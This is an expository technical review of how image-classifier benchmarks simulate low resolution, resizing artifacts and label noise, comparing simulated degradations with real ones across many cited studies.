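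This is an extreme case of aliasing, in which fine detail turns into a false, coarser pattern. A row of pixels can't hold a pattern that repeats more often than once every two pixels. If a striped shirt has one stripe every 2.2 pixels and a program keeps every second pixel, the new row shows one stripe every 11 pixels. Those 11 pixels span 22 pixels of the original, so the stripes appear ten times as far apart as they really are. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the example of a brick wall that turns into noise-like speckle. The remedy is to apply a low-pass filter, such as a blur, before discarding pixels. Averaging pairs of pixels is a crude form of such a filter.

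*Uniform Resampling vs. Image Blur* (Arslan, Vogelsang and colleagues, 2025) found that shrinking an image by a factor m and enlarging it again has nearly the same effect as a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of m/2 pixels. By this rule, reducing a 224-pixel image to 16 pixels and restoring its size is close to applying a blur with a standard deviation of 7 pixels. A classifier's score on shrunken images may therefore measure much the same thing as its score on simulated blur.

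### Vision-language models on shrunken images

In *LR0.FM*, Pathak, Marjit and colleagues (2025) tested 66 versions of ten vision-language models, including CLIP and several of its successors, on 15 datasets. They shrank each picture to 16, 32, 64 or 128 pixels square with bicubic interpolation, which computes each new pixel as a weighted average of nearby old ones. The usual preprocessing then enlarged the picture to the model's normal input size, often 224 pixels. Objects therefore stayed roughly their usual size in the input and mainly lost detail.

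A common measure of robustness in such tests is the share of accuracy that survives, $\gamma_n = A_n / A_{HR}$, where $A_n$ is accuracy at n pixels and $A_{HR}$ is accuracy on the sharp pictures. It flatters models that were hopeless to begin with. One model, ALBEF, identified 2.7% of sharp aircraft pictures correctly and 1% of those at 16 pixels, which is what guessing among 100 types would achieve. Its robustness was still 37%, among the higher scores. Pathak and colleagues multiply γ by a factor that approaches zero when a model barely beats guessing on sharp pictures:

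$$\Gamma_n = \gamma_n\left(1 - e^{-200\,(A_{HR} - 1/C)^2}\right)$$

C is the number of classes. For ALBEF on aircraft, the factor is about 0.06 and the corrected robustness is about 2%. For a model that beats guessing by 20 percentage points, the factor is almost exactly 1.

The correction doesn't account for a model that starts out accurate and ends up guessing. With ten classes, a model whose accuracy falls from 60% to 10% is doing no better than chance, but its Γ is still 17%. Subtracting the guessing rate from both accuracies before dividing would give zero.

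Average robustness over datasets also poorly reflects robustness on some of them. The ranking of the 66 versions by average robustness correlated at only 0.26 with their ranking on EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite images. Pathak and colleagues chose dataset weights that raised the correlation to 0.49. They recommend the weighted score for comparing models, but warn that it may not reflect a model's true robustness.

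The next table shows plain accuracy, averaged over the 15 datasets, for two models of similar size. The rows marked "with LR tokens" show results for the models with a remedy that Pathak and colleagues propose.

| Model | 16 px | 32 px | 64 px | 128 px | 224 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-CLIP | 28.1% | 53.5% | 65.2% | 68.8% | 69.6% |
| EVA-CLIP with LR tokens | 31.3% | 54.1% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 69.0% |
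| MetaCLIP | 23.4% | 47.0% | 62.9% | 68.5% | 69.4% |
| MetaCLIP with LR tokens | 30.2% | 51.0% | 62.6% | 67.3% | 67.9% |

The two models are almost equally accurate at 128 pixels and above, but their accuracy differs by 6.5 percentage points at 32 pixels. Testing them only on sharp pictures would not have shown this difference.

Larger models generally kept more of their accuracy. Models pretrained on DataComp-1B, a filtered dataset, mostly did better than those pretrained on LAION-2B, although DataComp-1B has at least 500 million fewer image-caption pairs. Versions with larger inputs, such as 336 pixels, were less robust than versions with 224-pixel inputs, perhaps because a 16-pixel image has to be stretched further to fit. These comparisons use already trained models that differ in several ways, so they can't establish what causes the robustness.

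Pathak and colleagues add LR tokens, which are small sets of trainable numbers, to the model's internal representation of each image patch without changing the original weights. They train the tokens to make the representation of a shrunken picture match that of the sharp one, using artificial pictures generated from 7,000 captions. At 16 pixels, the tokens raise accuracy by 3.2 points for EVA-CLIP and 6.8 for MetaCLIP, but they lower it by 0.6 and 1.5 points on full-size pictures. Pathak and colleagues also tried five super-resolution methods with EVA-CLIP, in which a network generates plausible missing detail. All five lowered its accuracy at 16 pixels, from 25.0% under that test's preprocessing to 20.9% at best.

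Pathak and colleagues present downsampling as a way to imitate cheap cameras and distant subjects, but all of these scores come from downsampled images, and the tokens were trained on downsampled images too.

### Shrunken images and native low resolution

Native low resolution arises when the picture is taken, because the subject is far away or the camera is poor. It differs from shrinking a larger image even in a very simple camera model. Suppose the lens and sensor spread each point of light with a standard deviation of one pixel. A face photographed from four times as far away is a quarter as wide in the picture, but the spread is still one pixel.

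To make the near photograph imitate the distant one, software must give it a total blur with a standard deviation of one new pixel, or four old pixels. The variances of successive Gaussian blurs add up, and the near photograph's blur already has a variance of 1, so the software must add 16 − 1 = 15, a standard deviation of about 3.9 old pixels. Averaging blocks four pixels wide adds a variance of only 1.25, so the total standard deviation is √2.25 = 1.5 old pixels, or 0.375 new ones. The shrunken face is therefore much sharper, pixel for pixel, than the distant face would be. Averaging also removes much of the sensor noise that would remain in a distant photograph.

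*A Unified Theory of Image Scaling* (Shocher, 2026) derives the correct filter for any camera whose blur is known. Shocher simulated photographs of flat textures at one, two and three times a given distance, then predicted the two farther pictures from the nearest one. Ordinary cubic downscaling had relative errors of 0.53 at twice the distance and 0.91 at three times, compared with 0.15 and 0.20 for the derived filter.

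On real photographs from two cameras, a rule that used a filter fitted to one change of zoom to predict larger changes scored only 0.2 to 0.6 decibels better than the usual practice of stretching the filter. Even a filter fitted separately to each pair of photographs left typical errors of about 2.5% of the full brightness range, partly because the pairs also differed in alignment, exposure and noise. A better blur filter therefore removes only part of the difference between shrunken and native pictures.

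Face recognition offers the best evidence on whether the difference between shrunken images and images captured at low resolution affects accuracy, because surveillance cameras capture many tiny faces. A survey, *Face Recognition in Low Quality Images* (2018), described experiments in which shrunken faces were poor substitutes for faces captured at low resolution. *Surveillance Face Recognition Challenge* (2018) introduced QMUL-SurvFace, a dataset whose images also vary in lighting and expression and contain obstructions, cluttered backgrounds and compression artifacts, none of which shrinking adds.

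Luevano, Öztürk and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Low-Resolution Face Recognition under Limited Data*, tested the same networks on synthetic and native low-resolution faces. They trained a compact network on faces shrunk to a chosen size and enlarged again to 112 pixels. The synthetic test measured how well the network could tell whether a sharp face and a shrunken one belonged to the same person. The real test measured how well it could find matches for native low-resolution faces from the TinyFace dataset among about 157,000 pictures. The TinyFace score is mean average precision, which is higher when correct matches rank nearer the top of the list. Two programs for cropping and aligning the faces gave two sets of scores.

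| Training faces | Shrunken faces, accuracy | TinyFace, learned alignment | TinyFace, padded crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 78.9% | 52.6 | 47.2 |
| Shrunk to 56 px | 80.3% | 54.7 | 49.3 |
| Shrunk to 28 px, cubic then area filter | 80.7% | 49.3 | 48.5 |
| Shrunk to 28 px, area then cubic filter | 78.8% | not reported | 49.2 |

Luevano and colleagues emphasise the training in the third row. It did best on the synthetic test of shrunken faces, but beat the 56-pixel training by only half a point. Compared with training on sharp faces, it scored 3.2 points lower on real faces with the learned alignment but 1.3 points higher with padded crops. A safer conclusion is that mild shrinking helped on real faces with both alignments, and that the synthetic test was a bad way to choose how much to shrink.

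The last two rows use the same resolution and differ only in which filter shrinks the face and which enlarges it. Swapping the filters lowered the score by two points on shrunken faces but raised it by 0.7 points on real ones with padded crops.

More elaborate methods lost their gains on TinyFace. In one, Luevano and colleagues put a small translator network in front of a recogniser that they had trained on sharp faces and left unchanged. Trained at 28 pixels, the translator raised accuracy on shrunken faces from 78.9% to 81.2% but lowered the TinyFace score with padded crops from 47.2 to 45.2. A larger recogniser without any low-resolution training did much better, with a correct match among its first five answers in 75.0% of searches, against 68.2% for the compact network trained at 56 pixels. Adding learned super-resolution and a translator to the larger network lowered its figure to 70.5%.

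Some tests whose results matter in practice still simulate low resolution only by shrinking images. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025) imitates security footage by shrinking computer-generated faces and enlarging them again, so that each small pixel becomes a uniform block. The blocks' hard edges add fine detail that an image of a distant face doesn't have, so a recogniser might respond to them differently than to a smooth blur. The test shows how accuracy changes as the blocks grow, but establishing the error rate on a real camera would require footage recorded at low resolution.

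### Apparent object size

Neural networks don't recognise objects equally well at every size, and the standard ImageNet procedure makes objects appear smaller in testing than in training. *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* (Touvron et al., 2019) traced the size difference to how software crops and scales the images. In training, it picks a random rectangle covering 8% to 100% of the image and scales it to 224 by 224 pixels. In testing, it scales the whole image until the shorter side is 256 pixels and keeps the central 224 by 224.

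Consider an object 100 pixels wide in a 500-pixel square picture. A training crop with a quarter of the area is 250 pixels wide, so scaling it to 224 makes the object 100 × 224/250 ≈ 90 pixels wide. In testing, the object is 100 × 256/500 ≈ 51 pixels wide. If the crop's side is a fraction q of the picture's side, the ratio between the two sizes is

$$\frac{r_{\text{test}}}{r_{\text{train}}} = q\cdot\frac{256}{224}$$

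In the example, q is 0.5 and the ratio is 0.57. Over all random crops, q averages about 0.71, so objects appear about 80% as large in testing as in training.

Larger test images should correct this, and the best enlargement should be about 1/0.8 = 1.25, or 280 pixels. Touvron and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 at 224 pixels and tested it at several sizes without changing it:

| Width of test image | 64 px | 128 px | 224 px | 288 px | 384 px | 448 px |
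|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 29.4% | 65.4% | 77.0% | 78.4% | 77.7% | 76.6% |

Accuracy peaks at 288 pixels, close to the prediction. A larger image also contains more detail, which could explain some of the gain, but not why accuracy falls above 288. When Touvron and colleagues briefly retrained the last layers at 384 pixels, on images prepared as they are for testing, accuracy reached 79.0%. This was higher than the accuracy of a network trained at 384 pixels from the start, which had the same detail available but still had the mismatch in object size.

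The retraining helps because image size also affects the network's final averaging step. At 224 pixels, a ResNet-50 averages each feature over 49 positions. At 64 pixels, it averages over only 4, so 29.8% of the averages are exactly zero, up from 0.5%, and the last layer receives values unlike those it was trained on.

The 29.4% at 64 pixels is therefore a poor measure of how much the network depends on detail, because the objects are also small and the averages unusual. Pathak and colleagues enlarged their 64-pixel pictures again before testing, and EVA-CLIP lost only 4.4 points. The two losses aren't directly comparable because the models and datasets differ, but accuracy at 64 pixels means little unless we know whether the software enlarged the pictures again before testing.

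Object size can also distort comparisons between resolutions. In *Resolution Switchable Networks for Runtime Efficient Image Recognition* (2020), training networks on several image sizes together raised accuracy at large sizes and lowered it at the smallest. Reducing the mismatch in object size between training and testing made both effects smaller.

*Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy: FixEfficientNet* (Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues, 2020) applies Touvron's correction to a newer family of networks and reports that the improvement remains on the new photographs in ImageNetV2. This is to be expected, since both test sets are cropped in the same way and photographers framed the pictures in both similarly. With a camera fixed above a car park, nobody reframes the picture for each car. Doubling the distance to a car halves its width in the picture, so no single test size suits both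 the near cars and the far ones.

Vision-language models show some of the same sensitivity. *Can't Find Waldo* (2026) added blank borders to images, which made the original content smaller when preprocessing shrank the whole image to a fixed size. Borders in both dimensions lowered accuracy by at most 10%, and models that accept images at their native size hardly changed. Borders in one dimension lowered accuracy by 5 to 18%, even though they added less blank area. The paper's explanation is that very wide or tall images disrupt how models encode position. Enlarging images to 1.5 times their size improved several models and harmed others.

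Resizing can also change an object's shape. *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026) tests a measuring model on images from a cheap handheld ultrasound probe. Forcing each image into the model's input shape squashed the heads along one axis and gave an average error of 49.5 mm, with every head measured too small. Letterboxing, which keeps the proportions and fills the rest with blank space, cut the error to 16.6 mm. The paper attributes about a third of the degradation to the distortion, but letterboxing removed about two thirds of the error and left a third. Even with the best preprocessing, the error was 6.9 times that on hospital images, so the change of device did matter, though much less than a test on the squashed images would suggest.

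### Decoding, resizing and numerical precision

The computer that trains a network and the device that runs it often use different software, so the same photograph file can give different results on each. *SysNoise* (2023) measures this on ImageNet and other tasks. Its researchers trained each network with one set of programs and then replaced them piece by piece:

- JPEG decoding. Some libraries use faster, less exact arithmetic to reconstruct the pixels.
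- Resizing, with 11 combinations of library and filter.
- Colour conversion, since some hardware stores brightness and colour separately.
- Precision. Many chips replace the usual 32-bit numbers with 16-bit numbers or 8-bit integers, which have only 256 possible values.
- Rounding inside the network. When a layer that halves an image's width gets 56.5 positions, some software rounds down to 56 and some up to 57.

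The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each change cost. The figures in brackets are for the worst resizer.

| Network | Original accuracy | Decoding | Resizing | Colour | 8-bit integers | Rounding up | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCUNet, for microcontrollers | 63.4% | 0.4 | 4.0 (9.3) | 0.2 | 0.0 | – | 10.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.4% | 1.0 | 0.8 (1.7) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 4.0 |
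| EfficientNet-B4 | 83.4% | 0.3 | 0.5 (0.9) | 0.2 | 0.3 | – | 2.3 |
| Swin-Base | 83.5% | 0.1 | 0.2 (1.3) | 1.0 | 0.6 | – | 3.6 |

Switching to 16-bit numbers made almost no difference to accuracy. Most other single changes had small effects compared with heavy noise or fog, but they apply to every image, and their effects add up. The combined changes made the ResNet-50 less accurate than an unaltered ResNet-34. Larger networks within a family usually lost less accuracy. The smallest network lost the most, which is unfortunate because small networks run on the most varied hardware.

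Training that improves scores on ImageNet-C didn't reliably help. DeepAugment, AugMix and a related method reduced the losses from decoding and rounding, but not those from resizing or lower precision. Adversarial training increased the losses from most of the changes. Adapting the network to its inputs during use also increased the losses in most cases. With one such method, the ResNet-50's average loss from resizing rose from 0.8 to 4.7 points.

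Picking a resizer at random for each training step worked much better. A ResNet-50 trained only with the Pillow library's bilinear filter scored 76.6% with that filter and 72.1% with the worst of five others. Training with random resizers kept accuracy between 75.8% and 76.4% on all six. As with noise training, though, the developer has to know roughly which resizers to include.

Two resizing methods with the same name can produce considerably different images. *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (2021) compares libraries by shrinking a picture of concentric circles from 200 to 40 pixels. Pillow widens its filter to match the reduction, so each new pixel draws on all the old pixels it replaces. The PyTorch and TensorFlow settings that the paper examined didn't widen the bilinear or bicubic filter, which produced false patterns. With the usual centred alignment,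 each new pixel in a fivefold reduction falls on the middle one of five old pixels in each direction. A bilinear filter of fixed width gives that pixel all the weight, so the program keeps only one pixel in 25, and it loses detail in the same way as the program that turned black and white stripes into solid black.

The number of resizing steps also matters. Shocher reduced 50 image crops from 2,047 to 255 pixels, either directly or in up to five steps, and found that with common libraries the route changed some of a classifier's answers. He did not measure whether the answers were right. Pictures that pass through several apps before reaching a classifier may also be reduced in several steps.

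Resizing can make benchmark scores inconsistent between papers. ImageNet-C pictures come already cropped to 224 pixels, but *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) notes that some earlier evaluations resized and cropped them again. Enlarging a picture to 256 pixels and keeping the central 224 removes 23% of its area, so those evaluations reported ImageNet-C scores for altered images.

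A network may also learn to rely on traces of this kind. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) trained networks to guess which dataset a picture came from. It then shrank each picture to 224 pixels, enlarged it again and subtracted the original. One network guessed correctly for 84.2% of normal pictures and 88.5% of these differences. The paper calls the differences a product of resizing, but they also contain whatever fine detail the shrinking removed, including traces of earlier compression. The differences let the networks identify a picture's source without recognising what it showed, and such cues could disappear when a deployed system processes its pictures differently.

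### Defences that resize the input

Researchers have also tried to use resizing to defend against adversarial attacks, because small changes in resizing can alter a classifier's answer. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017) proposes resizing each picture to a random size and adding a border of random width. Perturbations that an iterative search had fitted to one arrangement of pixels often failed when the picture was shifted or enlarged by a single pixel.

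Random resizing protects against an attacker who ignores it, but one who knows about it can look for a perturbation that works at most of the random sizes. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) lists random input transformations among the earlier ideas that did not work. It examines a newer defence, which combines a network's predictions for noisy copies of the picture at several resolutions. A standard automated attack left this defence with 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. Attacks designed for the defence reduced accuracy to 11% and 14%. The randomness and the way the defence combined its predictions had made damaging perturbations harder to find, but most of them still existed.

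The first version of that evaluation reported almost no remaining robustness because a programming error had allowed perturbations larger than the agreed bound. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes the error and argues that the remaining robustness is not trivial. It also reports that, for a strong version of the defence, the successful perturbations often changed what people saw in the picture. The bound assumes that changes of this size never alter what a picture shows, so some of those failures may reflect a problem with the bound more than a weakness in the classifier.

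## Artificial and real label noise

Unlike noise, blur and shrinking, label noise changes the labels rather than the images, so a photograph of a cat may be labelled "dog". In most experiments, researchers train a network on partly wrong labels and then test it on ordinary, correctly labelled images from the same source. A method can therefore do well on a label-noise benchmark without being tested on dark, blurred or distant images. Its score may also not show that it can handle real labelling mistakes, because software usually picks the labels to change at random.

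### Types of label noise

Let Y be an image's correct label and Ỹ the label it has in the training set. The transition matrix T gives the probability that an image x of class i carries the label j:

$$T_{ij}(x) = P(\tilde{Y}=j \mid Y=i,\; X=x)$$

With symmetric noise, every image has the same probability ε of a wrong label, and all wrong labels are equally likely. With K classes, each diagonal entry of T is 1 − ε and every other entry is ε/(K − 1). If there are ten classes and ε is 40%, a truck image has a 60% chance of keeping its label and about a 4.4% chance of getting each of the nine wrong labels.

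With class-dependent noise, some mistakes can be more common than others. Trucks may often be labeled "automobile" and hardly ever "frog", but a blurry truck is no more likely to be mislabeled than a sharp one. With instance-dependent noise, T also varies with the image, so the blurry truck can be more likely to be mislabeled.

Simulations of realistic mistakes don't always differ much from symmetric noise. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) tests a way of finding wrong labels on symmetric noise and on noise based on a trained network's confusions. If $C_{ab}$ records how often the network mistakes class a for class b, the probability of changing a label from a to b is

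$$p_{a\to b} = \eta\,\frac{\exp(C_{ab})}{\sum_{k\neq a}\exp(C_{ak})}$$

where η is the noise rate. Suppose that C contains proportions, and that the network mistakes 20% of trucks for automobiles and none for frogs. "Automobile" is then only $e^{0.2}$ ≈ 1.2 times as likely as "frog" to replace the label "truck". If C contains counts instead, the exponential has the opposite effect and sends almost all the errors to one class. Either way, the noise is class-dependent and ignores what is in the particular picture.

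### Loss correction

If T is known, a developer can allow for it in training. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) introduced two ways of doing this. Forward correction converts the network's probabilities $p_i$ for the true classes into predicted probabilities for the noisy labels:

$$\tilde{p}_j = \sum_i p_i\,T_{ij}$$

Training compares p̃ with the dataset's labels, and the finished classifier uses p. Backward correction instead multiplies the list of losses, one for each possible label, by the inverse of T. The result, averaged over the noisy labels, equals the loss for the correct label because T times its inverse is the identity matrix. Forward correction did better in the paper's experiments.

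Both methods assume that T is the same for every image in a class, and both need a good estimate of it. According to the survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), backward correction approximates T from the outputs of a network trained without correction.

Here is an invented example of what can go wrong. Half of a developer's cat photos are dark, and 70% of the dark ones have the label "dog". All other labels are correct, so 35% of all cat photos are mislabelled. The developer knows this overall rate and assumes that it applies equally to every cat photo:

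$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 0.65 & 0.35\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

The first row is for cats and the second for dogs. If p is the probability that a photo shows a cat, the predicted probability of the label "cat" is 0.65p. Dividing the observed frequency of "cat" labels by 0.65 should therefore give p. Suppose the network learns these frequencies perfectly.

| Photograph | Frequency of the label "cat" | Corrected probability of a cat | Answer |
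|---|---|---|---|
| Any cat, if the noise really is uniform | 0.65 | 0.65 / 0.65 = 1 | cat |
| Bright cat | 1.00 | 1 (the formula gives 1.54) | cat |
| Dark cat | 0.30 | 0.30 / 0.65 = 0.46 | dog |

This classifier would recognise every cat on a benchmark with uniform noise at the same rate. With the real errors it recognises half of them, and on a camera that works only at night it would recognise none. Using the correct rate for dark cats would give 0.3/0.3 = 1, but the developer would have to know that the error rate depends on darkness. If she estimated T from the photos the network most confidently classified as cats, she would look mainly at bright ones and conclude that there was no label noise.

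Correction also makes less difference in the uniform case than it seems to. The network would answer "cat" without it, because 0.65 is more than half. With two classes and images that people can identify with certainty, correction changes the answer only when most of the labels for such images are wrong.

### Selecting examples with a small loss

Another approach is to discard labels that look wrong. *Co-teaching* (2018) trains two networks at once. From each small batch of images, each network picks those with the smallest loss, meaning those whose labels best match its predictions, and the other network learns from them. The method relies on networks learning simple, correct patterns before they memorise individual mistakes, so that wrong labels have a high loss early in training.

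*Boosting Co-teaching with Compression Regularization for Label Noise* (2021) states that the classifier must already be reliable enough that the labels with a small loss are correct. The developer must also choose what share of the images to discard, which is difficult without knowing the noise rate.

The dark cats could break the first condition. Once the network has learned that 30% of dark cats have the label "cat", that label has a loss of −ln 0.3 = 1.20, and the label "dog" has a loss of −ln 0.7 = 0.36. Selection would then keep the wrong labels and discard the correct ones. But the network may first learn the shape of a cat from the bright photos and recognise dark cats by it. The wrong labels would then have the higher loss, and selection would work. The outcome depends on the network and the images, so the method has to be tested on real labelling mistakes.

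### Wrong labels from image search

In *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019) varied the amount of real label noise in two datasets. They collected pictures from Google image search, mostly by searching for class names, and asked three to five people whether each label was correct, gathering about 800,000 answers for 212,588 images. They then replaced a share of the training images in each dataset with wrongly labelled web pictures, using ten levels between 0% and 80%. For comparison, they applied symmetric noise at the same levels.

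One of the datasets, Stanford Cars, has 196 classes of car. Its real label errors depend on the picture. A Honda Civic looks much like a Honda Accord from the side, so side views are more likely than front views to be mislabeled.

The next table gives accuracy on correctly labelled Stanford Cars images, averaged over the ten noise levels. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training. Mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels. MentorNet gives less weight to images with a large loss. MentorMix, which Jiang and colleagues proposed, combines MentorNet with Mixup.

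| Training method | Pretrained, symmetric noise | Pretrained, web noise | From scratch, symmetric noise | From scratch, web noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70.0% | 82.4% | 53.8% | 77.7% |
| Dropout | 71.7% | 83.8% | 62.8% | 84.1% |
| Mixup | 73.1% | 85.0% | 64.2% | 82.5% |
| MentorNet | 75.9% | 82.6% | 56.8% | 78.9% |
| MentorMix | 78.2% | 86.9% | 67.7% | 83.6% |

For pretrained networks, MentorNet was the best of the older methods under symmetric noise, at 5.9 points above standard training. Under web noise it gained only 0.2 points, less than Mixup or dropout. The difference was larger with 40% wrong labels, where MentorNet raised accuracy from 69.3% to 80.9% under symmetric noise but lowered it from 82.2% to 81.9% under web noise. Plain dropout did slightly better than MentorMix when the network was trained from scratch on web noise, although Jiang and colleagues write that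 MentorMix consistently beats the other methods.

Web noise was much less harmful than symmetric noise in these tests. At a noise level of 80%, a pretrained network with standard training reached 60.0% accuracy with wrong labels from the web and 16.1% with symmetric ones. Jiang and colleagues suggest this is because wrongly labelled web pictures look more like the class they are supposed to show.

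Web noise may also seem harmless partly because the test set contains only the listed classes. In Mini-ImageNet, the other dataset, the images mislabeled "ladybug" include flies and other insects that belong to none of the 100 classes. If a network learns to call a fly a ladybug, that doesn't lower its score on a test set without flies, but an app that used it to identify garden insects would make that mistake.

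All of these figures are peak accuracies, the highest that each network reached at any point in training, as measured on correctly labelled images. A developer who has only noisy labels can't easily tell when to stop. On Mini-ImageNet with 80% symmetric noise, a pretrained network peaked at 76.1% and ended at 19.7%. With web noise it peaked at 76.3% and ended at 64.6%. (Mini-ImageNet's original images come from ImageNet, so the pretrained network had probably already learned from many of them with correct labels.)

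Jiang and colleagues take the smaller decline to mean that networks may not learn the correct patterns first when the noise comes from the web, which would undermine methods that select training examples by their small loss. But the decline may be smaller because memorising these errors does less damage. On Stanford Cars with 40% web noise, the pretrained network's accuracy peaked at 82.2% and ended at 81.4%, so it had learned useful patterns.

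### Human labels for CIFAR

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, kept the CIFAR-10 images fixed and collected new labels to compare with the known correct ones. Three paid workers labelled each of the 50,000 training images. Individual workers' labels were wrong about 18% of the time, and a majority vote reduced this to 9%. A harder set, called "worst", uses a wrong label whenever at least one worker gave one, so 40.2% of its labels are wrong. The mistakes are real, but this selection makes them much more frequent than they would normally be. The dataset, together with a similar one for CIFAR-100, is known as CIFAR-N.

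To test whether the errors depended on the image, Wei and colleagues divided each class into five groups of similar pictures and compared the groups' label frequencies with those of artificial class-dependent noise. The difference was far too large to be chance (p ≈ 10⁻³⁶) and was statistically significant for every CIFAR-10 class except automobiles. In CIFAR-100 it was significant for only about half the classes, so class-dependent noise may be a reasonable model for some of them. Some of the CIFAR-100 "errors" are also defensible. For example, workers often chose "man" for a picture of a man holding a flatfish that was officially labelled "flatfish".

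They then calculated T from the human labels and generated artificial noise with the same T. This is a stricter comparison than Jiang and colleagues', because both sets of labels cover the same images and have the same error rate and the same confusions between classes. They differ only in which images are mislabeled, such as which trucks get the label "automobile". The table shows accuracy on the normal CIFAR-10 test images after training on the "worst" labels or their artificial equivalent.

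| Training method | Artificial noise, same T | Human noise |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.7% | 77.7% |
| Forward correction | 86.9% | 79.8% |
| Backward correction | 86.8% | 77.6% |
| Co-teaching | 85.7% | 83.8% |
| ELR | 81.9% | 83.6% |
| DivideMix | 93.6% | 92.6% |

Standard training loses another 9 points on human noise, and the ranking of methods changes. Co-teaching is about a point worse than standard training on artificial noise but 6 points better on human noise, so anyone who relied on the artificial test would have rejected a method that works. The reverse happened to MentorNet on cars, although both methods favour images with a small loss. Real noise evidently doesn't consistently help or hurt this approach.

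ELR, which discourages a network from abandoning what it learned early in training, did better with human noise than with artificial noise on all five sets of CIFAR-10 labels. DivideMix, which treats images with suspicious labels as unlabelled, was the most accurate method in the table on both kinds of noise. On CIFAR-100, the type of noise made little difference to most methods. Standard training, for example, scored 56.7% with artificial noise and 55.5% with human noise.

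The small effect of loss correction on artificial noise is not surprising, because a network can predict the right class without correction if the correct label is still the most common one for each kind of image. Forward correction helped more on human noise, by 2.1 points, but left accuracy well below Co-teaching's.

Real noise was easier than artificial noise in Jiang and colleagues' study and usually harder on CIFAR-10. The two studies compared real noise with different kinds of artificial noise. Their real noise also differed, because web searches bring in images from outside the listed classes, whereas the CIFAR workers confused classes that all appear in the test. Neither study supports the general conclusion that real label noise is harder.

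Some findings from artificial label noise also hold for human labelling errors. *LARP* (2025) studies how much performance is lost by filtering a dataset once for several learning methods instead of separately for each. Its main experiments use uniform label noise, and it found similar behaviour with one set of human labels for CIFAR-10, 17.2% of which are wrong. This supports using uniform noise as a stand-in for human errors when studying this kind of filtering, at a moderate error rate.

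### When label noise reverses the link between ID and OOD accuracy

The studies above tested networks on images from the same distribution as the training images. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) also used test images from a different distribution. Miller and colleagues had found that, for many distribution shifts, models with higher in-distribution accuracy also have higher out-of-distribution accuracy. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues found that label noise can reverse this relationship, so that models with higher in-distribution accuracy have lower out-of-distribution accuracy.

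In one experiment, Sanyal and colleagues fine-tuned about 400 networks of different sizes, with different training settings, on satellite pictures of five types of place. In 90% of the training pictures, the type of place was matched to a region of the world, so a network could use the region as a shortcut. The out-of-distribution (OOD) pictures came from a later period and an ordinary test set without this artificial match.

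| Training labels | Fit to the training labels | Region predicts the label | Relationship between ID and OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | perfect | yes | positive |
| Label noise of 50% | perfect | yes | negative |
| Label noise of 50% | imperfect | yes | positive, but weaker |
| Label noise of 50% | – | no | almost none |

To fit noisy labels perfectly, a network has to memorise the wrong ones. When networks did this and region was a shortcut, those with the highest ID accuracy tended to have the lowest OOD accuracy. Choosing a network by its ordinary test score would then be worse than choosing at random. Stopping training early, limiting the network's size or regularising it more strongly could prevent this. Without the shortcut, label noise still destroyed the relationship between ID and OOD accuracy, but didn't reverse it.

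Sanyal and colleagues explain the reversal using a linear classifier with a few signal features, which determine the class, and many nuisance features, which don't. The classifier can't fit a wrong label using the signal features, so it memorises the label by putting small weights on nuisance features. These weights do little harm on ordinary images, where the nuisance features vary in both directions, but they do harm if a shift moves many of those features against their weights at once.

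Suppose an image has a score of 1, and any score above 0 gives the right answer. The classifier has n nuisance weights of size 0.1, and the shift moves each corresponding feature by 0.25 in the harmful direction, so the score falls by 0.025n. With 20 nuisance weights, the score falls to 0.5 and the answer is still right, but with 60 it falls to −0.5 and the answer is wrong. More training data with the same noise rate contains more wrong labels to memorise, and in the simulations this increased the number of nuisance weights. As the dataset grew, OOD accuracy fell, but ID accuracy rose because the classifier also learned the signal better.

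The general result gives a lower bound on the probability of an error after the shift. Let the nuisance weights have sizes between τ and M, let γ be the average harmful movement per feature, weighted by the size of the weights, and let σ measure how much the movement varies. If the original score is at most m, and m is less than τγn, then

$$P(\text{error}) \;\geq\; 1-\exp\!\left(-\frac{n\,(\tau\gamma - m/n)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2}\right)$$

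In the example with 60 weights and σ = 0.3, the bound is about 90%.

The condition on the direction of the shift is the hardest to meet. In their simulations, Sanyal and colleagues chose the shift after training, moving each feature in the direction opposite to the sign of its weight. ID and OOD accuracy were inversely related when the shift was within 45 degrees of the most harmful direction, and the relationship became more positive as the angle approached 90. They argue that shifts are rarely at exactly 90 degrees and that a slight deviation is enough for their result. But in the 300 dimensions of their simulation, a random direction is usually within a few degrees of 90, which is why Miller and colleagues' model predicts a straight line.

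A reversal therefore requires a shift that works against what the classifier has learned. This happened with the satellite pictures, where the networks learned to use region as a shortcut and the test removed its connection with the label. Similar shortcuts probably exist in many real datasets, but a noise rate of 50% is high, and the noise in these experiments was artificial. Human errors concentrate on ambiguous pictures, and the study doesn't test whether memorising these errors has the same effect.

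### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Medical datasets are useful for studying real label errors because doctors often disagree. In *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025) tested ten methods on seven medical datasets. Three of the datasets, two of eye photographs and one of chest X-rays, have errors that arose in clinical labelling. Ma and colleagues report that performance falls substantially under heavy artificial noise and under real noise. But the real and artificial errors are in different datasets, so harder images could account for some of the difference in performance.

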